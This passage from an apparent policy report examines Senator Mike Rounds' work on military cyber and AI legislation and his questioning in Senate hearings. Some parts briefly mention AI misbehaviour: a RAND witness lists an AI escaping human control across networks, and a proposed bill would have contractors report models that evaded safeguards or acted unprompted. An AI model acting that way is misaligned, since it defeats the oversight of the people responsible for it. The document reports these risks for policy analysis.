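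Rounds had more success with some of the other cyber provisions he claimed. Section 1501 requires the better budget coordination his office listed for the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out cyber operations. The office also claimed new authority for military operations to defend critical infrastructure, but the Congressional Research Service lists only a study on that subject, about how to make attacks on defense infrastructure more costly for the attacker. The office said only that Rounds supported the ban on DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI, now section 1532.

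### Earlier law on military cyber operations

If Cyber Command used commercial AI in a secret attack, it would rely on legal authority that Congress clarified in 2018, during Rounds' first term as subcommittee chairman. Section 1632 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA affirmed that the Secretary of Defense may conduct properly authorized military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones. The authority covers operations short of hostilities and in places without active fighting.

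Section 1632's most important change was to classify clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activities," which are exempt from the rules for covert action. For a covert action, in which the government hides its own role, federal law requires the president to approve it in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. Lawyers had disagreed about whether secret cyber operations outside a war zone qualified for the exemption. The change let Cyber Command carry them out under military orders without a presidential finding for each one. The section did not approve any particular operation, and the president could still decide who had to sign off.

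The main evidence of Rounds' role is that he led the Cybersecurity Subcommittee when the Senate committee drafted its bill, so he very probably worked on the text and supported it. But McCain chaired the full committee, the House had to agree, and the law doesn't list who wrote each section, so calling section 1632 Rounds' law would be an overstatement.

Congress created the post of Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy in the fiscal 2023 NDAA, while Rounds was ranking member. His office loosely describes it as "a position Senator Rounds created". He may well have proposed it, but he needed Democrats to accept it. The fiscal 2026 law strengthened the post by making the Pentagon's senior military adviser on cyber policy report to the assistant secretary.

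### What he claims in the fiscal 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its next defense bill by a much narrower margin, 18 to 9 (*SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). *Rounds Secures National Defense Victories*, from the senator's office, again separates the fiscal 2027 provisions he claims as his own from those he only supported.

The largest change Rounds claims credit for is a new Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) confirms that this official would be both the department's chief information officer, who runs its networks, and the secretary's principal cyber adviser. An under secretary outranks an assistant secretary, so cyber policy would have a more senior advocate in the Pentagon's budget disputes.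 Combining the jobs could also make the official who advises on cyber problems responsible for some of them.

Rounds also claims credit for a rule requiring AI models used by the department to give the sources of their information, which is meant to help stop the spread of foreign propaganda. Unlike his steering committee, the rule would directly affect which products the military can use. Several of his other cyber provisions call for plans or reports, including a strategy for cooperating with allies in the Indo-Pacific and yearly reports on how well the department secures its networks. Another would reduce the paperwork that AI, cyber and software companies face when they sell to the military.

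The most sensitive provision Rounds claims credit for would set rules for autonomous weapons and military AI tools. His office says the rules would require human judgment "when appropriate" without slowing the military or its suppliers. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under that standard, a commander may judge the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself, without a person controlling every shot.

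Writing that policy into law would make it harder for a future secretary to abandon it. In 2024 the roadmap asked committees to consider this, one of its weaker requests, and the Senate bill would turn it into firm requirements. Basumallik and colleagues found the Senate text much more detailed than the House text, which would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy. But they noted that the Senate text doesn't settle what happens to the existing process for waiving the directive when there is an urgent military need.

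It is hard to tell how much of this Rounds wrote. His office claims the rules on human judgment as his own. But among the provisions he supported, it lists a very similar one that includes testing standards, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. The two descriptions may refer to different parts of the same text.

Wicker reported the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) from committee on June 15, 2026, and it went on the Senate calendar, the bill's latest known step. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's October letter suggests that the committee leaders had not yet agreed on a final text, so the provisions Rounds claims were still only proposals. If they become law, the Pentagon may find them harder to ignore than earlier ones. Field found that the Senate's bill contained many reporting requirements and would restrict some officials' travel until they met set goals.

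### A different approach: making companies report

Most of the AI provisions that Rounds takes credit for tell Pentagon officials to study, plan or organize something. In October 2026, Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, put forward a bill that would instead place duties on contractors. It would cover those with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in 2025.

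The Secretary of Defense would have to issue the reporting rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Companies would describe their security measures and say who had access to their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They would also report cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

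The deadlines for new problems are much shorter. A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior after finding that the problem was material. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks put more weight on insider threats and theft by adversaries.

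Their approach would give the Pentagon facts that Rounds' steering committee could otherwise get only by asking. It would also cost the companies more, and the reports would be useful only if the department had enough qualified people to read them, which is doubtful given the GAO's staffing figures. Rounds' approach is easier to pass and leaves officials free to adjust as the technology changes, but it also lets them comply while doing very little.

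The two approaches are compatible, and Congress has already combined them to some extent. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 law directs the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and apply them to contractors. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* includes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, much like the store of incident reports in the Senate bill Rounds supports. Banks and Gillibrand would go further by making the companies report on their own models. Their bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, alone or as part of the NDAA.

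## What he asks in hearings and says in public on cyber, AI risk and China

Rounds explains his reasons more fully in hearings than in his bills. He picks the subjects, so the transcripts are good evidence of what he finds urgent and how his emphasis has changed. They are weaker evidence of his beliefs, because a senator may ask a question to help a witness or inform the public. He also holds closed sessions, where he may ask some of his hardest questions.

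### The March 2025 hearing on AI and AGI

On March 25, 2025, Rounds held a hearing on how the military could use AI in cyber operations. Jacky Rosen was the only other senator present. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong AI model earlier that year, and Rounds said that unless the United States acted soon, China "will not be playing catch up. We will." He wanted the Pentagon to build commercial AI into its cyber tools in a "secure, but rapid fashion", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

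Two of the three witnesses, Dan Tadross of Scale AI and David Ferris of Cohere, worked for companies that sell AI to governments. The third, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND, spoke about AGI. He asked the senators to imagine that a company announced a model able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1%. Mitre thought the arrival of AGI was uncertain but plausible enough to plan for, and he described five problems it could pose for national security:

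- A country might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that left its enemy unable to strike back.
- AGI could change the wider balance of power in favor of the countries that adopted it best.
- It could coach people without expertise in making dangerous weapons, such as destructive malware.
- An AI system might escape human control and act on its own across computer networks.
- The race to build AGI could itself lead to war if countries misread one another and struck first.

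Rounds told Mitre, "We can't slow down on the development of AI," because competitors would pull ahead. He asked how the country could press on while keeping the dangers in mind. Mitre agreed that the United States should stay ahead. He advised the government to track what companies' models could do, experiment with military uses and plan for emergencies, including a loss of control and a surprise Chinese lead.

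This advice helps least with the last of Mitre's five problems. If the race itself makes war more likely, moving faster could add to the danger, and emergency plans would only limit the damage. Rounds did not ask about this problem. He next asked Tadross about the military's unused data and "agentic warfare", in which AI agents do much of the staff work behind a commander's decision.

Tadross said the military often deleted or stored away records of its exercises that it could use to train and test AI. He also said China had spent at least $1.2 billion on data labeling in the previous year, while the US government had spent less than $100 million. Data labeling is a large part of Scale AI's business, so he had a financial interest in the comparison.

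Near the end of the hearing, Rounds asked whether industry and the Pentagon had a regular forum for exchanging questions and offers. Mitre and Ferris said such contacts were mostly ad hoc. Four months later, Rounds introduced his AGI and Cyber Command bills. The bills address gaps the witnesses had described, but he may have been planning them before the hearing.

### Human control over weapons

At the same hearing, Rosen argued for guardrails and for testing what AI systems can do. When Ferris said his company wanted to favor agility, she replied that people's lives were at stake and asked at what points a person should make the decision.

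Rounds then cited the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, where he said loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area for a target) had identified tanks and radar stations without a human in the loop. He asked the witnesses to compare three degrees of control: a person "in the loop" decides whether to fire, a person "on the loop" arms the system and lets it act, and a person "over the loop" takes no part.

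His main example was missile defense. A crew under attack by Houthi missiles in the Red Sea might have less than a minute to respond, and some existing defenses can fire automatically once the crew has armed them. Tadross said those systems follow clear triggers, and that the military would have to evaluate AI before trusting it in the same way. Mitre asked whether a weapon might need a kill switch in case it acted against its operators' intentions. Ferris did not think AI was ready to operate without human oversight.

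Rounds evidently sees a case for automatic defense when people are too slow. His view on attack was less clear, because he described the loitering munitions without approving or condemning their use. Rosen was more troubled. She asked why, if computers were going to make all the choices, the war shouldn't be fought as a video game to save lives. The question was rhetorical, and Rounds did not answer it. The rules on human judgment that he later claimed credit for similarly allow for automation.

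### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 limits on military AI became a practical matter for the subcommittee. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk. On March 6 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

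Jack Reed questioned Davies about this at Rounds' hearing on March 24 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations*, 2026). Reed said the department had not sent the committee the explanation the law requires, including which less drastic measures it had considered. Davies replied that the department had followed the rules. Rounds checked with his staff and supported Reed on the narrow point that the committee did not appear to have received the document.

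Reed also asked whether the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. Davies confirmed that it was, and Reed said it seemed odd to keep using something the department considered a risk. Davies answered that the department had allowed a reasonable time to replace it without harming operations.

Rounds then asked whether the 180 days left room for more negotiation, given how heavily the department relied on Anthropic. When Davies did not answer directly, Rounds asked again and pointed out that many of the alternative suppliers had Anthropic's technology in their systems. He said he assumed the talks would go on "in a business-like manner". Davies left the question to the department's lawyers, who were fighting the case in court.

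These questions suggest that Rounds wanted a settlement, or at least worried about the consequences of a sudden break. He asked for a classified briefing and criticized neither side. He didn't say whether a company should be able to restrict how the military uses its models.

### AI risk and rules for companies

Rounds talks more readily about what adversaries could do with AI than about AI acting on its own. In 2023 he worried about fakes, and in 2025 he stressed cyberattacks and the danger of China taking the lead. He acknowledged Mitre's warnings but did not say how likely he thought a loss of control was. He did, however, ask the Pentagon for guardrails in his AGI bill.

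He has been less definite about regulation. He was noncommittal at the first AI Insight Forum, and he did not propose rules for AI companies at the March 2025 hearing. A year later he asked Davies whether voluntary security programs were doing enough to protect small defense contractors from foreign hackers. The question suggested some doubt, but he did not call for mandatory measures. In October 2026 he joined a public discussion of AI at South Dakota Mines, a university in Rapid City (KOTA Radio, *AI Experts and Senator Rounds Highlight Opportunities, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

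John Thune, South Dakota's other senator and the Senate Republican leader, said in September 2026 that guardrails on the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Rounds is much closer to Thune than to Sanders because he accepts that AI is dangerous but opposes slowing its development. He has been vaguer than Thune, though, about guardrails for companies.

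### China and the case for speed

On China, Rounds mainly argues that the United States has to put AI to military use faster than its adversaries do. In April 2025 he said that after DeepSeek's release, competitive advantage would "be measured in weeks and months, not years", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). In November 2026, after speaking on an AI panel at the Halifax International Security Forum, a defense conference in Canada, he wrote that it was critical to stay ahead of adversaries "in implementing this technology". His post is reproduced on Votewiser's *Mike Rounds SD Republican Senator*.

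Mitre's testimony gives this argument some support. He told the subcommittee that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology had mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. But DeepSeek is weaker evidence than Rounds implied, because its release showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model but didn't show that China's armed forces were using AI well. Tadross gave a more relevant figure of 81 contracts between the Chinese military and language model companies in the first half of 2024, though the number of contracts doesn't show whether the tools worked.

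Rosen objects that speed can create new weaknesses. At the March 2026 hearing she warned that bad code could spread across a system before anyone caught it, and she asked for proper audits. Rounds had opened the same hearing by saying that "speed without security is not an improvement", and that the Pentagon should not put off today's problems. He emphasized security more than he had a year earlier, perhaps only because this hearing was about protecting networks.

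The two senators therefore disagree less than their opening remarks in 2025 suggested. Rosen starts from the need for guardrails and tests, while Rounds starts from the danger of falling behind. Rounds answers her by saying the Pentagon should build in security as it goes. That is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, which engineers can often patch, but less convincing for a system that might escape human control, because there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

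Rounds has said less in hearings about chip exports and skilled immigration. At a January 2026 hearing, Kirsten Gillibrand asked what Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips would mean for attacks on American infrastructure (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan*, 2026). The witness had not studied the question, and Rounds did not return to it. The best guide to his view on exports is still the roadmap he signed, which left open whether powerful AI systems should come under export controls. The best guide to his view on skilled immigration is his 2023 remark about Einstein. At the January hearing he talked about homegrown talent and said that Dakota State University, in his own state, produced perhaps 400 cyber professionals a year.

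### Cyber Command 2.0

Cyber Command 2.0, the Pentagon's plan to change how it builds its cyber forces, is meant to find and keep such people. Cyber Command depends on the military services for its personnel. The services have offered different pay, training and careers, and have often moved specialists to other work after a single tour. Private companies also pay much more.

Congress pushed for a change in section 1533 of the fiscal 2023 NDAA. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, oversees the resulting plan, which has 97 tasks. She used to work for the Senate committee, and Rounds credited her with much of the cyber language in past defense laws. The main changes are:

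- **Recruiting:** applicants and people already in the services can take a cyber aptitude test, and those who score well can move into cyber work.
- **Training:** the services teach the basics, Cyber Command trains people for particular jobs, and a new center will draw advanced courses from industry and universities.
- **Keeping people:** specialists get standard extra pay and longer careers in cyber, and units follow a schedule meant to prevent burnout.
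- **Technology:** another new center will help operators adopt AI and other commercial tools quickly.

In April 2025 Rounds asked about the plan's progress. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, said that Hegseth had cut the time for deciding how to carry it out from six months to 45 days. In January 2026 Rounds asked what authority and resources Sutton's office needed, and whether there was room for civilians and National Guard units. He also asked how young people could help develop cyber tools that use AI agents.

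Rounds asked several of his questions as much for the public as for the committee. He asked whether there was a place for "good guy hackers" and pressed a Joint Staff general to describe cyber teams' role in the American operation in Venezuela. The general would not discuss details.

His most important question was whether the United States should have a separate cyber service, alongside the Army and Navy. Gillibrand had just made much of the case for a bigger change, saying that none of the services treated cyber as a top priority, that they guarded their control over careers, and that the plan looked more like "tinkering" than a transformation.

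Hartman answered that a separate force would lose expertise that Cyber Command needs. For example, Cyber Command draws on the Air Force's knowledge to attack an enemy's air defense network. He also thought the plan was the best way to build the necessary force by 2027. Sutton said the two debates were separate because the new system for managing talent would work with or without a cyber service. Sutton's point is true of the tests and courses, but it does not address Gillibrand's worry that the services will resist giving up control. Rounds said he respected many supporters of a separate force but did not say whether he supported one himself.

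Progress since then has been mixed. In April 2026 Roger Wicker, the full committee's chairman, said the work was too slow and that operators were working overtime without new forces ready to replace them (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). General Joshua Rudd, the new head of Cyber Command, said the plan was reaching new milestones each month. But he added that the command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than the year before, and expected still more in 2026. The training center will not be fully running until 2031, although Sutton promised pilot courses much sooner.

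### Deterring cyberattacks

Rounds also wants adversaries to know more about what American cyber forces can do. In April 2025 Angus King, a Maine independent, complained that China and Russia faced no consequences for their cyberattacks. He argued that a deterrent only works if the other side knows about it.

Rounds put this idea into practice at the March 2026 hearing, when he asked Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defense of the Pentagon's networks, to describe American abilities in public "for deterrence's sake". Answering a series of short questions from Rounds, Stanton confirmed that the United States could sometimes cut an enemy's communications and blind its systems. When Rounds asked about making enemies see things that were not there, Stanton said manipulating data was also possible.

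He was less responsive to King's other complaint, about reported staff cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies and state election officials defend themselves. Rounds said only that the concern was "noted" and closed the hearing.

### One leader for Cyber Command and the National Security Agency

Rounds supports having one officer lead both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". He told the April 2025 hearing that persistent Chinese cyber threats made it "as important today as it has ever been". Hartman, then acting head of both, said a single leader could move quickly from watching an adversary to acting against it while protecting intelligence sources.

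Hartman was defending his own position, and nobody at the hearing argued for splitting the jobs. A reasonable argument for splitting them is that an attack can reveal how the agency has been spying on an enemy, and when one person holds both jobs, the agency has no independent leader to object.

The hearing also exposed another weakness of the arrangement, because President Trump had just dismissed General Timothy Haugh and both organizations had lost their leader at once. Reed and Rosen called the firing inexplicable, and Rosen demanded answers from Trump and Hegseth. Rounds praised Haugh and said losing such a leader "without strong justification is disappointing", but he did not blame Trump or ask for an explanation in the open session. He argued that the dual hat had kept cyber and intelligence work together during the change of leadership, and said it should remain when Haugh's permanent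 successor took over. The dual hat did remain, and by April 2026 Rudd held both posts.
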